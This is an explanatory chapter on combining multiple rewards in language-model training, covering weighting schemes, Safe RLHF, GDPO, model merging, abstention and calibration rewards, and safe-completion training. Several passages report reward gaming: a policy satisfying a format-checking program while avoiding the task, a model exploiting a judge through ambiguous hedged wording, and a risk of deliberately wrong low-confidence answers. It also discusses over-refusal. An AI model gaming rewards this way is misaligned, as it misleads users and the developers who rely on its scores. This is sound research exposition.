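Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, took the equally weighted average of scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and used GRPO to train three models on it. Despite the equal weights, the smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 while its meaningfulness score rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, probably because the training prompts were attacks designed to provoke unsafe answers. The same reward model supplied the training reward and the final scores, so some of the gains could come from errors in its scoring.

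The effect of a weight also depends on the spread of the score it multiplies. If correctness runs from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, equal weights let correctness move the total six times as far as format. The spread can also differ between prompts. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's June 2026 report on a reasoning model, warns that in a plain sum the score with the largest range would dominate, regardless of its importance.

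Adjusting the weights has even less effect when one goal is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. In one run, the policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit. Responses became clearly longer only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

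If two scores nearly always agree, on the other hand, as helpfulness and correctness did in HelpSteer2, the weights hardly matter.

### A balanced response that no weights select

Suppose a developer scores replies to "clean up this spreadsheet" on two dimensions, time saved for the user and care taken to avoid unwanted changes. If the assistant guesses everything, its reply scores (1, 0), and if it asks about every change, its reply scores (0, 1). If it asks one question, about the duplicate customers, and guesses the rest, its reply scores (0.45, 0.45).

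Suppose three replies are scored on two dimensions, and their scores are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third reply never gets the highest total, even if most users would choose it.

All three replies lie on the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one dimension without being worse on another. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the problem geometrically. Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line, with its slope set by the weights, across a plot of the options until it touches the last one. The balanced reply sits in a dent between the other two, so it is never the last option the line touches, whatever the slope. To address this, the paper proposes changing the weights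 during training.

A policy can still beat the balanced reply on average by guessing everything in half of its conversations and asking about everything in the other half. It averages 0.5 on both dimensions, compared with 0.45 for the balanced reply. A language model can learn such a mixture because it samples its responses. But in any one conversation, the user gets an assistant that either never asks or asks about everything.

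To favour balance within each response, a developer can score it by its worst shortfall from an ideal point z. Under this rule, named after the mathematician Chebyshev, the best response is the one with the smallest value of

max over k of λ_k · (z_k − r_k)

where λ_k is the weight on dimension k. With an ideal of (1, 1) and weights of 1, the three replies have worst shortfalls of 1, 1 and 0.55, so the balanced one wins.

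The Chebyshev rule has worked only partly in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested it in simple simulated environments, where it found several solutions in the concave parts of the Pareto front but missed others, even with eleven settings of the weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports trouble with related non-linear rules under PPO, where one variant made the training signal too noisy for PPO's clipping to control. The concave parts also matter only if the goals conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the Chebyshev rule to improve the software around AI agents, describes a test in which one candidate was best on both objectives.

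### A limit with an adjustable penalty

For some dimensions, a developer wants a minimum standard and has no use for an exchange rate. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, treated harm this way. They trained a reward model R on comparisons of helpfulness and a separate cost model C on comparisons of harm, and then looked for the policy that would

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

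where d is the limit on the average cost. To give the cost a meaningful zero, they also had raters mark each response as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to give unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

Reinforcement learning can't impose the limit directly, so the method turns it into a penalty. The policy trains on R − λC, and after each batch the multiplier λ changes as well. A simple rule for this is

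λ ← max(0, λ + α · (average cost − d))

where α is a step size. Suppose that d is 0, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and the latest batch has an average cost of 0.4. λ rises to 1.2. A helpful but risky response with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 was worth 1 before the change and is now worth 0.8. A cautious response with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0 stays at 0.9 and overtakes it. Once the average cost is below the limit, λ falls again and helpfulness regains influence.

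Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds. The share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful. The penalty doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round brought new comparisons, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the ratings more consistent. Raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

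The researchers also compared the adjustable penalty with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one dimension but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, if λ settles at 1.4, a fixed weight of 1.4 has the same best policy. The adjustable penalty therefore mainly saves the developer from searching for the right weight, and it is no better than a weighted sum at reaching the balanced spreadsheet reply.

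A policy can also meet a limit on the average by being careful in some conversations and careless in others. If the developer requires an average of at least 0.4 for care in the spreadsheet example and maximises time saved, the best policy guesses everything in 60% of conversations and asks about everything in the other 40%. Dai and colleagues first applied their constraint to every response, but relaxed it to an average because the strict version was too hard to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee even the average, and replaces the constraint with one that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while a frozen model generates text.

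### Gates, strict priority and all-or-nothing scoring

A gate works on each response separately. The score r_k counts only if a more important score r_m reaches a threshold t:

gated r_k = r_k if r_m ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Microsoft AI used a gate for safety. If a judge found that a response broke the safety policy, the response got the lowest possible reward, regardless of its other scores. In an earlier audit, the reward model for general quality had given at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the policy, so a weighted average wouldn't have reliably penalised them.

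To solve their problem with response length, Liu and colleagues used a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. Under ordinary GRPO, the gate raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the gate, the weights also began to work as intended, and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

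Strict priority goes further than a gate. In Microsoft AI's version, a secondary score has an effect only if every rollout in the group has the same primary score. For example, if two of four rollouts produce a broken spreadsheet, GRPO trains on correctness alone, but if all four files are correct, it trains on tone or initiative. The method therefore gets a training signal from groups where a correctness reward alone would provide none. It suits coarse primary scores such as pass or fail, because scores with several decimal places would almost never tie.

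In all-or-nothing scoring, a response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 if it misses any of them:

R = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_n

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Reflection used this rule for prompts with about 22 criteria each. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it led to more fully successful responses than averaging the criteria did, or than mixing the average with an all-or-nothing term. For simpler instructions, such as a word limit, a response had to pass both a short program and a judge who checked that it had really addressed the request. With the program alone, the policy learned to satisfy the check and avoid the task.

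Rewarding only responses that meet every criterion requires a policy that is already fairly good. If a policy meets each of 22 criteria 90% of the time, independently, about 10% of its responses meet them all, and a group of 16 rollouts will usually contain a success. At 80% per criterion, only 0.7% of responses meet them all, and about nine groups in ten contain no success to learn from. An overly strict judge also causes good responses to go unrewarded. If it wrongly fails a met criterion 2% of the time, independently, a response that meets all 22 has only a 64% chance of earning the reward.

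The table applies these rules to the three spreadsheet replies. The threshold for the gate and for all-or-nothing scoring is 0.4.

| Rule | Guesses everything (1, 0) | Asks about everything (0, 1) | Asks one question (0.45, 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Worst shortfall (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Time saved, gated on care | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
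| Strict priority for care | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the rules pick the balanced reply, but two of them do so only because the threshold is 0.4. At 0.5, neither of those two would reward any reply, so the developer now has the problem of choosing thresholds instead of weights.

### How GRPO blurs several rewards

GRPO normalises the summed rewards within each group, which can erase differences between dimensions. Liu and colleagues show this with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. In the spreadsheet case, the first reward could be for a correct file and the second for asking about duplicates.

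Suppose the first rollout earns no reward and the second earns one. The totals are (0, 1), which are 0.5 below and above their mean. Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides the summed squares by one less than the number of rollouts. Here it is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and dividing the distances by it gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second rollout instead earns both rewards, the totals are (0, 2), the distances from the mean are 1, and the standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71, so training reinforces the second rollout equally whether it did both things well or only one.

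GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalises each reward before adding:

A = w_1 · (r_1 − mean r_1) / std r_1 + … + w_K · (r_K − mean r_K) / std r_K

Here the means and standard deviations come from the group. A second normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. The table does not show this second normalisation.

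| First rollout's rewards | Second rollout's rewards | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row shows a tie that GDPO doesn't break. Liu and colleagues say GDPO yields non-zero advantages in a similar case, where three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each reward's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets cancel when added with equal weights. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, GRPO can't distinguish rollouts with the same weighted sum, and that separate normalisation usually can.

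Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calls, mathematics and code. They used models with 1.5 billion parameters for tool calls and 7 billion for the other two tasks, and averaged the tool-call figures over five runs.

| Task | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
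| Mathematics (AIME) | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Code (CodeContests), three rewards | Tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Code (CodeContests), three rewards | Over the length limit | 83.0% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
| Code (CodeContests), three rewards | Programs with bugs | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO usually scored a few points higher than GRPO. On AIME, both methods lost some accuracy in exchange for shorter answers, but GDPO lost less. With the gate on length, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy, and 12.3% of its responses exceeded the limit. In 2025, other researchers had proposed removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO. This change also separates (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the tool-calling model trained with it never produced the correct format.

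### Objections to separate normalisation

Dividing each reward by its own spread changes how much it counts relative to the others. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, eight produce a correct file and 15 reply in an acceptable tone. After normalisation, the gap between a right and a wrong file is about 1.9, while the gap between good and bad tone is 4. A single lapse in tone then lowers the normalised reward about twice as much as a wrong file, although both rewards have a weight of 1. This helps if the uncommon behaviour is valuable, such as a well-chosen question that only one rollout asks. It does harm if the judge marked the tone as bad by mistake. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that in GRPO, dividing by a small spread amplifies noise. Normalising each reward separately exposes every dimension to this risk.

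*What Broke & Why* reports that four variants of GDPO did no better than a single reward in which secondary scores counted only for correct answers. The book attributes this to separate normalisation, which it says dilutes the signal for correctness. The evidence comes from the author's own run logs, and one of the four runs ended when the hardware ran out of memory, so the results are a reason for caution about GDPO more than a proper test of it.

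*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares GDPO with GRPO more systematically, using four coding models trained with seven rewards each, for properties such as valid syntax, passing tests and speed. GDPO's average score on four coding tests was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of the models and 1.6 points higher for the largest.

Their own method scored highest at every size, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points over the better of the other two. It keeps GRPO's weighted total, so the developer's exchange rates survive, and divides by a different quantity:

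A = (R − mean R) / √(sum of the correlations between all pairs of rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1 unless the reward is the same for every rollout. In the two-rollout case, the better rollout gets 0.5 / √1 = 0.5 when the totals are (0, 1) and 1 / √4 = 0.5 when they are (0, 2). Hu and colleagues' method therefore doesn't make the distinction that motivated GDPO, but it still did better on code, so the distinction may matter less than this small example suggests. Neither group tested conversation, where fallible judges score tone or initiative.

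### Choosing the trade-off after training

All these methods fix the trade-off before training ends, so a developer who wants a different one has to train again. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model per reward instead, all from the same starting model, and then average their parameters:

θ = λ_1 · θ_1 + … + λ_N · θ_N

where θ_i is the full list of parameters of the model trained on reward i, and the mixing weights λ_i add up to 1. With one model trained for brevity and one for thoroughness, a developer can produce any mixture of the two in seconds.

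A network's output doesn't depend linearly on its parameters, so it isn't obvious that averaging them should work. The method relies on fine-tuning to leave the models close together, and it fails for models trained from scratch. Tests on LLaMA-7B used pairs of reward models. On summaries, where one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy, the averaged models covered nearly the same range of trade-offs as separate training runs with different weighted sums. They did slightly worse than the separate runs on news articles and slightly better on Reddit posts. For the assistant task, the reward models all scored whether an answer was adequate, so that test provides less evidence about dimensions that conflict.

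SteerLM, a method that researchers at NVIDIA also published in 2023, sets the trade-off between attributes in the prompt. First, a model learns from human ratings to score a response on each attribute. That model then labels a large set of conversations with scores, and supervised fine-tuning teaches the policy to write each response given the prompt and the response's labels. An optional last step repeats the fine-tuning on the policy's own responses. After training, the user or developer can request, say, helpfulness 4 and verbosity 1. *HelpSteer* used a 13-billion-parameter model to predict nine attributes and trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on the labels.

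Nothing in this training checks that a response has the levels requested. Wang and colleagues tried to correct this in SteerLM 2.0, with a target that follows from Bayes' rule:

P(y | x, a) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x)

where a is the set of requested levels. The policy samples several responses, the attribute model estimates how likely each is to have those levels, and training moves the policy's probabilities towards the target. Correlated ratings are a harder obstacle. If helpful responses in the data are nearly always correct, the model sees few examples that would teach it to vary one without the other. The method can also damage the model's language. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a re-implementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, meaning that the text was improbable by ordinary standards.

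Newer work builds on both ideas. *Steerable by Design* (2026) moves the conditioning into pretraining and uses SteerLM-style attribute lists as a baseline. *SURF* (2026) chooses the weights for successive runs so that the resulting trade-offs are evenly spaced along the Pareto front. Recent large models mostly take requests for particular attributes in plain language. Reflection, for example, trained Beam on constraints such as response length and format, placing 70% of them in the developer's message and 30% in the user's.

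### Weights for individual users

Rame and colleagues also proposed their method as a way to serve people with different preferences. They argue that fixing the trade-off before training leaves the decision to engineers and can misrepresent minority groups. With averaged models, a developer can try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the one a particular user likes best. If the user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the trained rewards, and the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, one of them is the best possible for that user. In a test on image captions with simulated preferences, setting the mixing weights equal to the user's weights worked well.

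Finding a real person's weights is harder, as Chen and colleagues showed when they tried to predict individual rankings from personal information. Personal weights may be more practical for concrete matters such as length, but even then the right weight depends on the request. Someone who wants one line about freezing rice may want three pages for a travel plan, and a fixed weight on brevity can't capture both preferences. An instruction such as "keep it short unless I ask for a plan" covers both cases without requiring a separate set of parameters for each user.

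Some dimensions are also poorly suited to personal weights. A user who could turn accuracy down and agreement up would get an assistant that flatters them, and a low weight on safety could harm other people. Reflection's tiers let users change how Beam helps them but not its safety rules.

### Merging specialist models

A developer can avoid putting all the rewards into one run by training specialist models separately and then merging them. Each specialist is trained with rewards suited to its own tasks, so unit test results and tone scores rarely have to be put on the same scale.

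For Beam, Reflection first fine-tuned the student model on the data of both its agentic and its alignment specialist, including responses that the specialists had written themselves. This alone didn't bring it up to their level. In the on-policy distillation that followed, one specialist acted as teacher for each of the student's responses, and the student learned to minimise

KL( π_student ‖ π_teacher )

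averaged over the tokens of the response, with no other reward. The choice of teacher depended on the type of task. The agentic specialist taught all the mathematics and code, and the alignment specialist taught all the conversation, safety and abstention. They shared instruction following equally, and split some tool-use tasks 60 to 40 in favour of the agentic specialist.

The table shows some of the results. A dash marks a teacher that Reflection did not use for that area.

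| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | – | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and abstention) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

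Reflection notes elsewhere that chance can shift such scores by one or two points, so differences that small mean little. The clearest loss is on DeepSWE. The largest gain is on the banking tasks, perhaps because the merged model combines the alignment teacher's training with the agentic teacher's stronger reasoning. The knowledge and abstention score shows that merging preserved an ability the agentic teacher almost entirely lacked. The comparison does not include scores for tone or conversational quality.

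A merged model might also show each teacher's habits only in certain contexts, which Reflection calls "split-braining". To test for this, the team put hard reasoning problems into conversational prompts. The models still reasoned well, but they sometimes failed to respond to small changes in a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they showed the alignment teacher's behaviour. An assistant with this problem may be considerate in a chat but much less so when the same user asks for help with code.

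Microsoft AI merged three specialist models, one for science and competitive coding, one for agentic work, and one for helpfulness and safety, mainly by supervised fine-tuning on their responses. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but 2% of the tokens, because solutions to science problems are long. The team found it important to balance the mixture by number of examples, and reports that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety. A short round of reinforcement learning then improved style and safety and reduced unnecessary refusals. During this round, reasoning on complex tasks slowly got worse unless the team kept some science and coding problems in the mixture and allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens.

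## Deciding whether to answer: uncertainty and refusal

An assistant may decline to answer because it doesn't know the answer, or because the answer could help someone cause harm. In both cases, developers have to decide how much the reward should penalise a bad answer compared with an unhelpful refusal. They also have to measure both kinds of failure, because a policy that declines everything never gives a bad answer.

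### Why scoring accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a blank. Suppose a model is asked when the village library opened, and its best guess has a 10% chance of being right. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. The researchers prove more generally that under such scoring, abstention (declining to answer for lack of knowledge) is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

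Kalai and colleagues expect base models to guess even before benchmark scoring has any effect. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, they expect a base model to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. Post-training could correct this guessing, but developers tend to optimise for popular benchmarks. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may score an admission of ignorance below an answer that is fair overall but contains false claims.

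### A threshold for answering

A developer can change the incentive by giving abstention a reward of its own. Let a correct answer earn a, an abstention b and a wrong answer c, with b between the other two. If the policy's answer is right with probability p, answering earns p · a + (1 − p) · c on average. This is more than b when

p > (b − c) / (a − c)

Reflection gave Beam a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

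*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above λ / (1 + λ). It suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the required confidence t in each question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

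| Scheme | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Beam | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| *Honesty over Accuracy*, homework | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| *Honesty over Accuracy*, medicine | 1 | 0 | −100 | 99% |

Beam's scheme and the homework scheme are equivalent in GRPO. Doubling Beam's rewards and subtracting 1 gives the homework scheme's rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes.

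The policy can learn when to abstain without calculating p. Suppose four of eight rollouts abstain, one answers correctly and three answer wrongly. With Beam's rewards, the group's mean is 0.375, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If three of the four answers are right instead, the mean is 0.625 and the abstentions become less likely. Over many questions, the policy can learn to abstain on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong. However, the threshold describes an ideal policy, and a real one may misjudge its chances of being right on new questions.

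*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on several models and datasets in which the size of the reward for abstaining controlled the trade-off between reducing wrong answers and preserving accuracy. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### How Beam learned to abstain

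Beam rarely abstained at first, so the team built a supervised fine-tuning set with about two abstentions for every correct answer. The examples had to come from Beam because models differ in which questions they can answer correctly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, an earlier version with some abstention training attempted each question 16 times at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it replies. The team took abstentions from questions on which this version mostly abstained and otherwise answered wrongly, and correct answers from questions on which it was mostly right and otherwise abstained.

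For reinforcement learning, the team generated short factual questions from documents in the pretraining data, such as which Texas newspaperman is credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili" (Wick Fowler). They filtered out questions with several valid answers, false premises or answers that change over time. They also dropped questions whose sampled responses all earned the same reward, then sorted the rest into five bands by mean reward and drew equally from each. Each question in the low-reward bands also needed at least one sampled response that abstained. A judge compared each rollout's answer with one verified by web search. These questions made up only about 3% of the training mixture.

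During training, Beam made confident errors less often on held-out questions, while its accuracy stayed roughly stable on questions whose answers it had known beforehand. Longer reasoning tends to make models commit to an answer, and training also reduced this side effect. Of the test questions on which Beam abstained at low effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

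The team notes that this training changes when Beam answers but doesn't add to its knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, an outside test whose index accounts for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the released model scored 10.8, above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (6.6) but well below GLM-5.3 (22.6). A low score can come from missing knowledge as well as from guessing, so the index doesn't measure abstention alone.

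### The hedging exploit

Reflection first used a five-level reward, a design it credits to Microsoft AI. For Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, a judge rated each response for factuality and confidence. Confident correct answers earned the highest reward, followed by hedged correct answers, abstentions, hedged wrong answers and confident wrong answers. This kind of reward can encourage a model to give its best guess with a warning, which is often what a user wants.

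Neither company gives its exact values, so suppose a confident answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, a hedged answer earns 0.8 if right and 0.3 if wrong, and abstaining earns 0.5. If the answer has probability p of being right, hedging earns 0.3 + 0.5p on average. This beats both abstaining and answering confidently when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, which seems a sensible range for hedging. But the judge has to infer confidence from the wording, and Beam's policy learned to exploit this. A policy could do so, for example, by using ambiguous wording that the judge read as confident when the answer was right and as hedged when it was wrong. With a 50% chance of being right, such an answer would earn 0.65 on average, compared with 0.55 for an honest hedge.

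Reflection replaced the five levels with three and used a stricter judge, which penalised responses that gave several answers or none. The judge counted a hedged answer as an abstention and scored it 0.5, whether it was right or wrong. The team didn't want to treat hedged answers as wrong, because other parts of the training need the model to offer tentative answers, and penalising hedging might have made it too ready to decline in those parts.

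The new reward removes the incentive to word answers ambiguously, but it also removes any reason to prefer "I think it was Wick Fowler, but I'm not sure" to "I don't know". Reflection's equation for the spread of behaviours implies that the model should choose between two equally rewarded responses in about the same proportions as it did after SFT. The examples used to teach abstention and the rewards in other parts of the training therefore determine whether a user gets the tentative answer.

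### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed confidence threshold of one half suits a pub quiz better than a question about drug doses. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. An earlier attempt had used the penalty t / (1 − t), with the target t chosen at random, but the model behaved almost the same at every target. *Honesty over Accuracy* had used separate models for different penalties, and its researchers argued that one model doesn't have the capacity to suit every attitude to risk.

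He and colleagues trace the earlier failure to GRPO. Suppose half the responses in a group are abstentions and half are wrong answers. With a target of 0.9, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −9. With a target of 0.1, the rewards are 0 and −0.11. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. The size of the penalty can affect the advantages only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

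The researchers therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets could then dominate an update. To prevent this, they multiplied all rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b. This scales every outcome for that target equally, so the threshold does not change. They raised b from 0 to 1 during training, so that early updates reflected the full difference between targets and later ones were steadier.

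Raising the accuracy target for a 4-billion-parameter model from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore learn to follow different targets, although its accuracy still fell short of the 90% target.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and state how confident it is, which leaves the threshold to the reader. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

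R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

If the answer is right with probability p, averaging over the two outcomes gives

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

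The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating honest confidence is always best. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.7, for example, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating either 100% or 40% gives 0.40.

An honest attempt with any chance of success earns more than a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence when the penalty is the Brier score. The deliberate error is perfectly calibrated but earns exactly 0. With the logarithmic score, another standard measure for forecasts, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the deliberate error would earn. The proof by Damani and colleagues covers only scores with a limited range, such as the Brier score.

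This reward still gives models little incentive to try on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01 to it, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary correctness reward. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) warns that calibration rewards may teach models to be deliberately wrong with low confidence. It proposes a reward with separate terms for correctness and calibration, plus a third term to prevent this behaviour.

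Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary correctness reward. To compute calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy.

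| Measure | Before training | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy, six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The correctness reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar datasets, as the exam argument implies, and RLCR improved it with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model can have low calibration error without being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that was right on 62.1% of HotpotQA questions and stated 62.1% confidence every time would have no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, which is only slightly better. Given one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50%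 by chance.

Later work looks for better sources of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning gets a training signal only from confidence values that appear in the rollouts. If a model almost never gives 40% as its confidence, training has few chances to reward that value when it would be right.

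Stating confidence as a number has practical drawbacks too. Software that acts on an answer needs a separate rule to convert the number into a decision, and He and colleagues count avoiding this step as an advantage of their method. In conversation, numbers can sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

### From refusal to partial help

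Even when a model can answer correctly, there may be good reason to withhold some or all of the answer. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, treated refusal as a behaviour with several parts. Researchers described the desired response for each class of request, such as a short refusal, a sympathetic refusal for someone at risk of self-harm, or full compliance. They broke these descriptions into simple statements, such as that a response contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and the researchers added a weighted combination of the results to the ordinary reward.

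The decision to refuse a request still depended heavily on how it was worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious.

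Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead of the user's apparent intent. In SFT, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores helpfulness h from 0 to 1 and another scores safety s from 0 to 1. The reward is

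r = h · s

A response can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a useful and safe alternative. The table applies the formula, with invented scores, to a question about car thieves' methods. OpenAI's policy allows only broad overviews of this topic.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
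| Overview of common methods and how to prevent them | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| The same overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The overview scores much higher than the refusal, so training rewards the model for finding the safe part of an answer. Yuan and colleagues aim to maximise helpfulness strictly within the safety policy, but the last row shows that when the reward is a product, a large gain in helpfulness can outweigh a minor violation. Safe RLHF allows a similar trade-off between conversations because it limits average harm. Microsoft's safety gate prevents this trade-off by giving the lowest reward to any response that breaks the policy.

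OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about as safe as the other on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its failures were less severe. The helpfulness scores cover only responses that the grader marked as safe, so the two models' averages may come from somewhat different sets of prompts.

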